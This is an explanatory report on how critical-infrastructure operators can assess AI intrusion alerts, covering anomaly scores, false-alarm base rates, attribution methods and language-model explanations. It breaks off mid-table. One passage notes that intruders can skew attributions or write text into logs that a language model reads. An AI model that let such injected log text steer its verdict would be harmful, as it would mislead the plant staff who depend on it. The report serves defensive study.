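# Teaching operators of critical infrastructure to question AI intrusion alerts

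## What an AI intrusion alert is and who has to check it

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment or power supply. Much of this equipment now connects to office networks and the internet, so intruders can reach it. Vendors sell machine-learning systems, called detectors, that watch for intruders by scoring network traffic or process data. When the score is high enough, the detector raises an alert, a message that there may be an intrusion, and someone has to decide whether there is one.

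At a large company, the person who checks an AI intrusion alert is usually a security analyst, whose job is reviewing alerts. At a water works, it may be the operator on shift, who runs the plant and is not a specialist in security or machine learning. That operator may leave an attacker in control of the pumps by dismissing a real intrusion, or cut off a town's water unnecessarily by believing a mistaken alert. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, "safety" in operational technology (OT) means physical safety, because these systems control things like dams and wastewater treatment and can harm people or property.

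Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply, and for now their tools are noisy enough to detect easily. The FBI's announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The technical signs it lists concern login services and web interfaces more than industrial controllers, but a coordinated intrusion also knocked out controllers at more than 30 Minnesota water systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*).

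### From the water tank to the screen

A hypothetical water plant has one storage tank. A pump fills the tank, a valve lets water out to the town, and a sensor measures the level. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, switches the pump on when the level falls below 2 metres and off when it reaches 4. An intruder gets onto the plant network and sends the controller a false level of 1.9 metres. The pump keeps running, and the tank fills towards the brim.

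The detector receives copies of the network messages and of four signals: level, inflow, outflow and pump state. Software divides this stream into overlapping ten-minute windows, each starting a few seconds after the one before. A model calculates the expected signals for each window. Engineers trained it on months of ordinary operation, so it has learned how flow relates to level without anyone specifying the relation. Water is entering the tank faster than it leaves, and at these flow rates the level should have risen by 20 centimetres in ten minutes, but the reported level has not changed.

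The next step turns that mismatch into an anomaly score. A common method takes each signal's error (measured value minus predicted value), divides it by that signal's usual error, squares the result, and averages over all signals. If the usual error for the level is 2 centimetres, an error of 20 centimetres is 10 times the usual size, which becomes 100 after squaring. The other three signals are normal and contribute about 1 each. The score is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or roughly 26, compared with about 1 for an ordinary window.

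Finally, engineers set a threshold by running the detector on normal data and picking a score that only a small share of windows exceeds, say one in a thousand. Here that might be 4.6. A score of 26 is far above it, so an alert appears on the operator's screen with a time, the score and perhaps a ranking of the signals that contributed most (feature attribution).

Nothing in this chain measured hostility. The detector measured distance from normal, and a level sensor that had simply jammed at 1.9 metres would have produced the same score of 26. Nor does the score alone locate the trouble. Machine-learning anomaly detection does not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker manipulated, as Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, point out, and this makes the root cause hard for operators to diagnose. (ICS stands for industrial control system, a near-synonym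 of OT.)

The tank's detector is an anomaly detector, which learns from normal operation only and flags whatever departs from it. A supervised detector learns from examples that people have labelled as attack or normal, and outputs a class, such as "port scan", a sweep for open network connections. Its alert therefore names a kind of attack, and the name can be wrong. The method is weak in OT because few plants have a stock of recorded attacks to learn from, so researchers make their own. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describe modifying a chemical plant simulator to generate more than 200 attacks.

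Anomaly detectors avoid that problem and can in principle catch an attack nobody has seen before. But they need enough normal data, and engineers struggle to find good settings without attacks to test against. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* describes both difficulties as often overlooked. A detector trained from April to September, for example, has no data from a January night. *GeCos Replacing Experts* argues that heavy machine learning makes alarms hard to interpret, while hand-built expert systems take too much work at each site. As a middle way, it presents a detector that derives comprehensible models of normal behaviour from a plant's historical data. For the tank, such a model might be the rule that the level changes with inflow minus outflow, which any operator could check.

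### False positives and benign triggers

A false positive is an alert about something that did not happen. A benign trigger is a real event that the detector reported correctly but that has a harmless cause. In everyday talk, people in security call both false positives. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch alerts for an organisation. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." When the researchers asked what people meant by such remarks, they found that most of these alarms were benign triggers.

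Two cases from the same interviews show the difference. One customer sold a piece of furniture, apparently a drop-down table, and every sale set off an alarm for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Those alarms were false positives, since nobody had attacked a database. Other customers ran outdated versions of Java with known security holes, which the detector reported repeatedly. Those reports were correct, but the companies knew about the old software and had chosen to keep using it.

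At a plant, the typical benign trigger is work on the equipment, such as a technician recalibrating the level sensor or a contractor plugging in a laptop to update a controller. Radio interference on a factory's wireless network is a borderline case. It makes message timings irregular, and according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, timing-based detectors cannot distinguish this from a coordinated intrusion. The resulting alert is a benign trigger if it says "irregular timing" but a false positive if it says "intrusion".

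The sorting matters because false positives and benign triggers need different remedies. Engineers can reduce false positives by retuning the detector. Retuning it to ignore maintenance is dangerous, because an intruder reprogramming a controller may look just like a contractor doing the same work. Confirming that a trigger is benign requires knowing who was meant to be doing what, and people at the site have that knowledge.

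The 99% figure should not be applied to water plants. It was one analyst's estimate, from a study of SOCs whose tools mostly matched known signatures; only two of the 20 survey respondents used anything based on machine learning. The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers still applies at a plant, and an anomaly detector should, if anything, produce more benign triggers than a signature tool, because any unusual day can set it off.

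### How often an alert is real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the tank's detector scores 10,000 windows a day and that one window in 100 days contains an attack. Suppose also that the detector raises a false alert on 0.1% of normal windows and catches 95% of attack windows.

In 100 days the detector scores a million windows. One contains an attack, which gives 0.95 real alerts on average. The other 999,999 give about 1,000 false ones, or ten a day. So 0.95 out of some 1,001 alerts is real: one in roughly 1,050. In general, with *p* for the share of windows that contain an attack, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

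*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A better detection rate hardly moves the result. With *d* at a perfect 100%, one alert in about 1,000 is real. The false-alarm rate moves it a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Real alerts among all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 in about 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in about 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 in about 106 |

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how often attacks happen. If one window every day contained an attack, about one alert in 12 would be real at the original settings. An operator who learned in a quiet year that alerts can be ignored would be badly wrong during an attack campaign.

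The calculation is simplified, because it counts windows, whereas a real attack usually spans many of them, and false alerts come in clumps. It also leaves out benign triggers, which add more alerts. The share of alerts that are real threats varies widely across working SOCs and looks higher than one in 1,050. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' respondents judged one investigated alert in 100 to be an actual threat, and another judged 50 in 200 to be. Both figures come from office networks, so they are weak evidence about a small plant. Yuan and Zhang nonetheless warn, in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, that high false-alarm rates can overwhelm operators and lead to unnecessary shutdowns. Somebody also has to find time to review ten alerts a day.

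### Who reviews the alert

In a large SOC, an alert reaches a specialist. The teams that Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had analysts at several levels of seniority, engineers who configured the tools, and incident responders. Most had software that combines logs and alerts from many systems. Written procedures, called playbooks, set out what to do with each type of alert. These analysts know what an attack looks like on a network and can check whether the same address has appeared elsewhere.

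The analysts who check alerts often do not know the site. Five of the seven SOCs worked for outside customers and saw only the data that the customer agreed to share. One analyst described customers whose network diagrams were classified, so the person judging the alarm would never see them. Another recalled a flood of ICMP traffic, which computers use to test connections. The networking team sat at the next desks but did not know where the traffic came from, because somebody had installed a new security tool and told nobody. If people in the same office do not hear about a change, an outside SOC is unlikely to hear that a water plant replaced a valve this morning.

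Outside SOCs also pass many alerts on to their customers. An engineer at one SOC said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, and a lead analyst at another said that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut anything down. A customer that hires a SOC thus hands over the first check of an alert but still has to decide what to do about the alerts passed on to it.

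In a small utility, checking the alert may fall to one operator. Operators typically have an engineering background or worked their way up from technician. The operator knows that the contractor is in the pump house, that the level sensor has stuck twice this year, and what the tank looks like from the window, but may not know what port 502 is for or whether a neighbouring utility saw the same traffic last night. Outside help is growing. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that a new group was offering water utilities in those US states free cybersecurity support in November 2026, and counts rural utilities among the country's most vulnerable infrastructure operators.

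### What industrial practitioners say about AI detection

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, which offers the closest evidence on people in OT. They observe that AI can detect attacks on industrial systems, but that plants seldom use it and nobody had established why. They asked the practitioners how they handle alarms now and what they would want from AI.

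The researchers' 2024 poster divides the work practitioners described into three stages. Before an incident, staff set up the rules that raise alarms. During one, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response. Afterwards, they review the data to improve the rules. Most AI research has focused on the first stage, detection, but the practitioners often struggled with the later stages, especially with diagnosis, which means finding out what is wrong and where after an alarm goes off. Fung and colleagues therefore propose AI tools that help with diagnosis and with pruning bad alarms, in addition to tools that raise more alarms.

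Several obstacles keep AI detection out of plants. Many sites collect too little data to train a model, and practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists regulatory requirements and a lack of technical capability. To build trust, the researchers recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model behaves before they depend on it.

The industrial companies interviewed for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) all used detection rules they had written themselves, although these took time to set up, relied on subjective judgement and could miss unforeseen anomalies. Only two companies had developed their own AI detection, and four others had bought it. By contrast, 80% of the industry papers that the study identified reported successful use of self-developed AI. The study counted all kinds of faults as anomalies, so it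 is better evidence about readiness for AI than about intrusions.

Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is. The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, so "the operators' perspective" in the paper's subtitle covers more than people on shift in a control room. The finding about diagnosis is still the most useful one here, because operators have to diagnose AI alerts, and the practitioners found diagnosis hard even with alarms whose rules they could read.

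### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's classification ("attack" or "not an attack") when it is wrong. Operators can also over-rely on the absence of an alert, for example by noticing an odd tank level and doing nothing because the detector hasn't raised one.

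Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's verdict when it is right. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a famous case from 2013 at the US retailer Target. Intruders were installing software to steal customers' card data when the company's $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm. The SOC in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The researchers suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool, and note that staff had switched off its ability to delete malicious files automatically. They add that most SOCs avoid such automatic responses because frequent false positives have made them distrust the tools.

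The rarity of attacks is another reason for the same habit. At the invented water plant, an operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss the attack. Escalating every alert would very probably catch it, but would also mean calling out an engineer for about a thousand false alarms.

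## What the explanation attached to an alert can and cannot show

Operators can neither dismiss every alert nor escalate every one, so they need a way to tell them apart. The most readily available information is the explanation on the screen, which may be a percentage, a bar chart of contributing inputs, a list of badly predicted sensors, a broken rule or a paragraph of text. Each comes from a different calculation and describes how the detector reached its output, which does not by itself establish what is happening at the plant.

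### Confidence scores

A classifier typically outputs one number per class, scaled so that the numbers add up to 1, and the screen shows the largest as a percentage. Operators can use this percentage to order a queue, because an alert at 90% resembles the attacks in the training data more than an alert at 60% does. They can read it as the chance of an attack only if someone has checked the classifier's calibration by comparing scores with outcomes and found, for example, that about 75 of every 100 alerts at 75% were attacks.

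Even a calibrated score depends on the data used to calibrate it. If engineers used test data in which half the windows contained attacks, a score of 75% means that such scores are three times as common in attack windows as in normal ones. At the invented water plant, where one window in a million contains an attack, a score with the same ratio raises the chance of an attack to about three in a million.

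A language model's stated confidence is an even looser guide to whether an alert is correct. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, as normal or critical. With each label, the model reported a confidence between 0 and 1. It generated this number as part of its text, and the researchers neither calibrated it nor used it in the decision.

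### Feature attribution: SHAP and LIME

Feature attribution takes a finished score and divides it among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. Write *N* for the set of all *n* inputs, *S* for any group of them, and *v*(*S*) for the model's average score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The Shapley value of input *i* is

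φ*ᵢ* = Σ over all *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The Shapley value of input *i* is the average change in the score when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The factorials count these orders. The baseline, which is the score with no inputs revealed, and all the Shapley values add up to exactly the score on the screen.

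Suppose a supervised detector at the water plant scores a command sent to the pump controller:

| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 |
| Unusual write command | +0.45 |
| Night hour | +0.25 |
| Known device | −0.05 |
| Score | 0.75 |

The write command's 0.45 is the average of how much it raises the score when it is revealed before the night hour and after it. It raises the score from 0.10 to 0.45 when revealed first, an increase of 0.35, and from 0.25 to 0.80 when revealed after the night hour, an increase of 0.55. The night hour raises the score by 0.15 when revealed first and by 0.35 when revealed second, so it gets 0.25. Together the two facts raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits the extra equally between them. The known device lowers the score by 0.05 in any order.

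Suppose a contractor sent the command from a registered laptop at 2 a.m., during agreed maintenance, or an intruder took over the same laptop and sent the same command at the same hour. The inputs are identical, so the score is 0.75 in both cases and each bar has the same length in one as in the other. The attribution correctly explains the score, but it cannot distinguish the contractor from the intruder because the work order that would do so is not among the inputs. The intruder even benefits slightly from using a known device. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), which applies a modified SHAP to signals from a nuclear reactor, likewise notes that an anomaly alone does not confirm an attack.

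With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the Shapley values. It hides various groups of inputs, records the score each time, and fits a weighted linear formula whose coefficients are the estimates. LIME also makes altered copies of the input and fits a linear formula near the original, but uses the plain coefficients as its scores. Both methods usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same alert can rank the inputs somewhat differently.

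An attribution is faithful if it reflects what drove the score, so it can reveal that the model relied on a poor reason. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) examines a network dataset for which the explanations highlighted the minimum "time to live", a counter that routers reduce as a packet travels. Most benign traffic had the value 31, while malicious traffic often had higher values. The paper acknowledges that this pattern is specific to the dataset, since the counter reflects the network path and the settings of the sending machine. A network specialist who sees this feature ranked first can suspect that the model has learned the layout of a test network, but a plant operator would probably not know enough about the counter to suspect this.

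### Prediction errors and broken rules

An anomaly detector that predicts each signal can provide a simpler list, with the signals ranked by prediction error. In the tank example, the level contributed 100 of the 103 points in the sum, so it would come first. The ranking shows which reading the model predicted worst, which may not be the reading somebody changed, because a plant responds to a false value and the response spreads to other signals.

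Fung and colleagues describe a case from SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore built with real industrial equipment. The attacker raised the reading of one chemical sensor, which made the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger an alert. The alert came more than 100 seconds later, after many other signals had drifted in response, and the drift made it hard to trace the attack to the right sensor.

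A matched rule is easier to read. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, wrote rules for industrial systems from engineering knowledge: inflow should roughly match the change in tank level, opening a valve should increase flow, readings should stay within range, and values should not change too quickly. Their detector measures the size of each violation, takes the worst one in a recent window, and tracks how long each lasts. On two public datasets, it produced 4 and 21 false-alarm events, compared with 328 and 127 for a standard machine-learning method.

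When a broken rule raises an alert, an explanation that names the rule almost certainly gives the real reason for the alert, and an operator can repeat the comparison by hand. But the explanation doesn't identify what broke the rule, since a jammed level sensor, a leak and an intruder all break the rule relating inflow to level. The rules also cover only the relations that someone thought to write down.

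Some detectors combine rules with a neural network. *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for ordinary network traffic, which generates its own rules from data and shows the analyst which conditions an alert satisfied. The researchers report that these records were more stable than attributions computed afterwards from a neural network. They also removed some rules by hand because the rules depended on quirks of the recordings, the same problem as with the time-to-live counter. When the neural network contributes to the verdict, the readable rule shows only some of the reasons for it.

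### How often attribution finds the manipulated part

In 2024, Fung and colleagues ran the fullest test of attribution on plant data. They compared eight attribution methods, and plain ranking by prediction error, on 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators. Sixty-seven came from recorded attacks on SWaT and a related water distribution testbed, and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The researchers knew which sensor or actuator had been changed each time, so they could check where each method ranked it.

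Plain prediction error, taken at the moment of detection, put the manipulated part near the top this often:

| Type of detector | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Statistical method (PASAD) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 24% | 55% | 66% |

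With the best of these detectors, an operator who went straight to the top-ranked part would have gone to the wrong place six times in ten. An earlier study reported success on eight of the ten attacks it evaluated, but SWaT contains 32.

The more elaborate methods did no better at the moment of detection. The three best of the eight (SHAP, a related method called LEMNA, and saliency maps, which use the model's internal gradients) placed the manipulated part 19% to 26% of the way down the list on average, against 14% to 19% for plain error. One possible reason is how engineers adapt SHAP to plants. A detector that predicts many signals has no single output to explain, so they usually explain the signal with the largest error. If the manipulation was elsewhere, the analysis starts from the wrong signal.

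Timing made a large difference to the rankings. They were generally worst when the detector reacted within 50 seconds of the start of an attack, when the data still consisted mostly of normal operation. They were usually best for alerts raised after 50 to 100 seconds, and later alerts suffered as other signals drifted. When the researchers gave LEMNA a window that began exactly with the attack, the manipulated part moved higher in the list, to between 8% and 11% of the way down. Because nobody knows the start time during a real attack, the researchers suggest running attributions afterwards on the plant's stored data, where a person can try several windows. A weighted average of methods, computed 25 to 50 seconds after detection, did better than any one method alone.

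Attacks were also harder to locate when the manipulation was small or the target was an on/off actuator, such as a pump or a simple valve. Even with the favourable window, the three machine-learning methods placed on/off actuators 25% to 33% of the way down the list, compared with 3% to 6% for actuators with a continuous range and 8% to 20% for sensors. A false command to the water tank's pump would therefore probably be harder to trace than a false level reading.

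Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners to rate how useful such lists would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of ten parts that left out the culprit 5% of the time scored 4.29, compared with 2.86 at 20% and 1.57 at 40%. The top-ten lists in the table left out the culprit between 28% and 65% of the time. The practitioners were rating hypothetical displays, and several were security engineers or consultants, so their ratings are a weak guide to what an operator would do with a real display.

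### Newer attribution methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved on parts of this, unevenly. Ordinary SHAP scores each reading at each time step, so someone has to add up the scores. *ShaTS* (2025) instead treats all the readings from one device in a time window as a single input. In one attack on a chemical sensor, ordinary SHAP gave the true target only 17.8% of the total score and spread the rest across many others, while ShaTS isolated the target more clearly. In another attack, neither method identified the manipulated valve. ShaTS put most of the weight on a different valve, which may be worse for an operator than a vague chart.

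Two papers from 2026 report very different results on SWaT. In *From Graphs to Gradients*, Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) score each plant state by how unusual it is and measure how much each variable contributes to that score. Their top-ranked variable was almost always a true cause once the model covered enough of the plant, while GNNExplainer, the one competing method they tested, stayed near zero. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists its results attack by attack. On its top-three measure, the method scored zero on 14 of 36 attacks, full marks on 13 and partial marks on 9. The two papers use different measures, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. The attack-by-attack list is more useful to a plant choosing a product, because an average can hide a whole class of attacks that the method misses. A single well-chosen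 picture is weaker evidence than an average. *ASTRO* (2026), for example, includes a SHAP chart of one confirmed attack in which the targeted level sensors and nearby pumps rank highest.

An explanation based on the Shapley value can also point to the wrong sensor. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) examines pairs of sensors whose readings depend on each other, with only the second sensor anomalous. In some cases, a test using the Shapley value identified the first sensor as the anomalous one, with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew. A possible intuitive explanation is that the evidence lies in the disagreement between the two readings, and the Shapley value divides a joint effect between them, as it did with the write command and the night hour. A simpler test using one fixed term of the formula kept this error reasonably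 small. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026) proves that, for sensors that do not depend on each other, an optimised one-term test makes exactly as many errors as one using the full Shapley value. That proof does not cover the sensors in a water plant, which depend on each other because flow determines level and level controls the pump.

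All these results compare a ranking with a known answer, so they don't show whether seeing the ranking helps anyone diagnose an alert. Research on office networks has paid somewhat more attention to users. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, 2025) compared SHAP, LIME and two other methods on real alerts from a university SOC, and worked with its analysts to identify the features that matter. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a system that translates attributions into terms that analysts use and isolates the packets that probably caused the alert. Kumar and Thing report better scores than an earlier system on some computed measures and similar scores on others. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but an explanation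 can agree with experts and score well on computed measures and still fail to help someone notice a wrong verdict.

### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these outputs into sentences, and in several recent designs for plants that is all it does. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built such a system for a tank level and a heated vessel. Detectors attribute an odd reading to a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted in transit, or leave the cause undetermined. A language model on a local computer then writes two or three sentences. Before the text reaches the screen, a program verifies that it states the detectors' cause, uses only numbers found in the evidence and recommends a check that suits the cause. If the text fails, a fixed template replaces it.

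The program accepted 1,296 of 1,300 texts over 260 incidents, with four language models. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted texts and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four all came from one small model, which for instance described growing noise in a sensor as a steady offset. Two texts gave the 40 seconds between the first trigger and the decision as how long a sensor had been stuck. The program could not catch this misuse of a real number. Many texts quoted no measurement and mostly restated what the cause means. The smallest model quoted a measurement in 14% of its texts and the largest in 65%.

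The detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted text about those incidents repeated the error. The design requires the texts to give the cause the detectors chose. There is a good argument for this, since the detectors were right in 90% of incidents, while the language models were right in 47% to 59% when Klymenko gave them the same evidence and asked them to find the cause themselves. The incidents were synthetic faults rather than intrusions, and no operators took part.

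Kong and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering the input. Their system uses a model to label a Modbus message, then has the same model copy out the parts that support the label. When the researchers kept only the cited parts, the label stayed the same, with no drop in confidence, in 95.64% of cases. When they deleted only the cited parts, the label changed in 73.15% of cases, which suggests that the label usually depended on them.

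Deleting the evidence changed the label for 95.27% of messages labelled critical but only 44.19% of those labelled normal, a difference the average does not show. In more than half of the normal verdicts, then, the stated grounds were not needed for the verdict. This matters because people stop looking after a normal verdict. The model also proposed "what-if" edits, single changes to a message that should reverse the label, but only 23.43% of them worked. An operator should therefore be wary of a sentence such as "this would have been normal with a different function code". The researchers leave evaluation by domain experts to future work.

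Sometimes the language model makes the decision as well as explaining it. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on water-plant data, in which a fixed procedure normally decides. When the plant's state matches no known pattern of normal operation, however, the language model gives both the verdict and the reasons. The operator needs to know whether the procedure or the model decided, because in the unclear cases there is no separate decision behind the explanation. The paper gives only one worked case to show the quality of the explanations. The model named a valve and a pump as suspects, and the attack log confirmed that the attacker had forced that valve open. No operators tested the system.

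Designers have several ways to keep the explanation accurate. In the system from Kampourakis and colleagues, the language model must cite the identifiers of the broken rules, so a reader can look them up. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports no false alarms outside the four attacks in a run of 1,400 time steps, and no invented attack tactics. The second result was measured after a filter had removed implausible reports, so it shows that the system as a whole invented no tactics in four attacks, but not how often the model does so before filtering.

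*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which audits AI agents in industrial settings, distinguishes factual, referential and logical errors. For the water tank, a factual error would be citing a water level that no sensor reported. A referential error would be advising the operator to inspect a second pump that does not exist. A logical error would be concluding that the tank is draining after stating that more water is entering than leaving. An operator is well placed to catch all three if the explanation makes claims specific enough to check.

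### Why a convincing explanation can worsen checking

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 24. They report that participants were willing to accept output from less accurate models if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst thought that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that experience with the tool would show which cases those were.

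That bargain depends on recognising the other 40%. An analyst who closes many alerts a week may learn to recognise them. At a plant where a real attack may never have happened, staff learn very little from experience about how the tool behaves during one. The finding also comes from participants recruited partly through professional contacts, and it covers what they said they would accept, not how often they accepted a wrong verdict.

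An explanation helps someone check a verdict only if it tends to look different when the verdict is wrong. In Klymenko's experiment, every text except four with a formatting fault passed the checks, whether the detectors had the cause right or wrong. An operator who knew that the detectors were right 90% of the time should therefore have stayed 90% sure after seeing that a text had passed. In practice, a fluent paragraph with real measurements in it is likely to make people surer than that.

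The explanation also directs the operator's attention. If the text attributes the alert to the level sensor, the operator will naturally check the level trend next. The trend will agree with the text because the text was generated from it, so the operator feels that two sources match when there is only one. Rastogi and colleagues warn that junior analysts may put blind faith in an authoritative-looking explanation they do not fully understand, and that senior analysts may ignore good advice because the explanation looks too simple. They argue for both effects but measure neither. The two effects correspond closely to over-reliance and under-reliance.

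Explanations can still be useful. Suppose the bar chart shows +0.25 for the night hour, and the operator knows that the plant always cleans its filters at night. The operator can then see that the hour is a weak reason and discount that part of the score, though not dismiss the alert, since the write command remains. This works because the operator knows a fact that the detector lacked. Operators can apply such knowledge more easily if they have already formed a view of the evidence, which is one argument for having them state a reason before they see the AI's verdict.

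### Fitting the explanation to the role and the moment

Designers answer much of this criticism by saying that explanations fail when everyone gets the same one. In interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts doing a first check wanted a short summary, the known warning signs and a next step. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. Participants rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions in real time. People investigating an incident afterwards wanted far more information, including how alerts were connected. A manager said that a percentage would mean more with context about how the tool had produced it.

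The researchers therefore propose a system that first shows a brief reason and gives more detail on request, depending on the person's role, the urgency and the stage of the work. They report a pilot in which analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with this design, against 64% with basic explanations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the confidence score is calibrated, because trust that closely follows an uncalibrated score is still misplaced.

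The reply is right about overload, and it also applies to plants, provided the explanation is given to the operator in terms of the process. An analyst can use "Function code 16 from an unusual source", but an operator needs something like "Something has told the pump to keep running although the tank should be full", which points to things the operator can inspect or compare with another instrument. Wording the explanation this way does not make the alert more accurate, however, and a mistaken explanation may well be easier to accept when it uses familiar terms and arrives at the right moment.

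### Explanations under attack

An intruder can influence the explanation as well as the alert, because both depend on data that the intruder may be able to change. Fung and colleagues found that attackers with enough access can weaken attributions by manipulating several parts at once or by changing values more stealthily. With the favourable time window, LEMNA placed the manipulated part about 7% of the way down the list in attacks on a single part, and about 25% down in attacks on several. Saad and colleagues point out that network intruders can also alter the visible features of their traffic and still carry out the attack. If a language model takes log entries as input, that input includes any text an intruder has managed to write into them.

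The intruder at the water tank changed only the level reading, and the level correctly appeared at the top of the list. If the intruder had also falsified the inflow reading to match, there would have been no mismatch. The intruder could also have disturbed an unrelated signal more strongly, so that the operator looked at that signal's bar first.

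## Giving a reason before seeing the AI's verdict

An operator who reads the AI's explanation first starts with whatever the detector highlights, which an intruder may have influenced. One possible remedy is for the operator to study the plant's own data and write down a reason before seeing the AI's conclusion. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, with conflicting results.

### Three working orders

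Most alert screens show the verdict before the explanation. At the invented water plant, the operator would read "attack, 75%" and then see the bars for the write command and the night hour. Designers add the explanation so that people can reject a verdict that rests on poor grounds, but an operator who already knows the AI's answer may read the bars only as support for it.

Showing the explanation before the verdict should weaken this anchoring, the tendency of the first piece of information to sway later judgement. The operator considers the bars before opening the verdict. But the AI has still selected what the operator considers, and if nearly all the bars point upwards, the operator can guess the verdict.

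In a stricter order, the operator gives a reason before seeing any verdict from the AI. The operator looks at the level, the flows, the pump state and the message log, and writes, for example, "Level flat for ten minutes with more water coming in than going out. Sensor has stuck before. Nobody has looked at the tank yet." The AI's verdict and explanation then appear. This should stop the verdict from replacing the operator's own checking, and it leaves a record of what the operator thought independently. This report uses "explanation-first" to mean only that the person gives a reason first, but the term has no settled definition and could also describe a screen that shows the AI's explanation before its verdict.

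*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes almost the same sequence for accountants. The accountant records an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before seeing a language model's output. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces a wrong first answer.

Even with the verdict hidden, operators know from the alert that the detector found something, so the alert's wording matters. *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, from MIT EECS, describes an experiment on emergency calls in which a biased AI strongly influenced people when it told them what to do, such as calling the police. When it only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions. By the same logic, "unusual tank level, 02:14" leaves an operator freer to make their own judgment than "attack: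 isolate the pump controller". At a plant with hundreds of signals, the screen would also have to show which part of the plant is affected so that the operator knows where to start.

### Right verdicts with weak reasons

Asking operators for a reason before they see the AI's verdict assumes that they can give one. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this assumption in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* with 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking region. The SOC monitors industrial controllers as well as office systems. A search of 257 documents had found only one comparable study, with four analysts.

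The researchers took six cases from alerts the SOC itself had received some weeks earlier and gave the analysts their usual tools and access rights. Each analyst had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was real or a false alarm and to write down why. Three reviewers then judged the reasons. They generally accepted a reason if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it would help another analyst, but they always rejected it if the verdict was wrong.

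The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, or 83%. They gave a valid reason for only 22 or 23 of those 60 (the paper's counts differ), which is under 40%.

| Case | True answer | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Valid reasons, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
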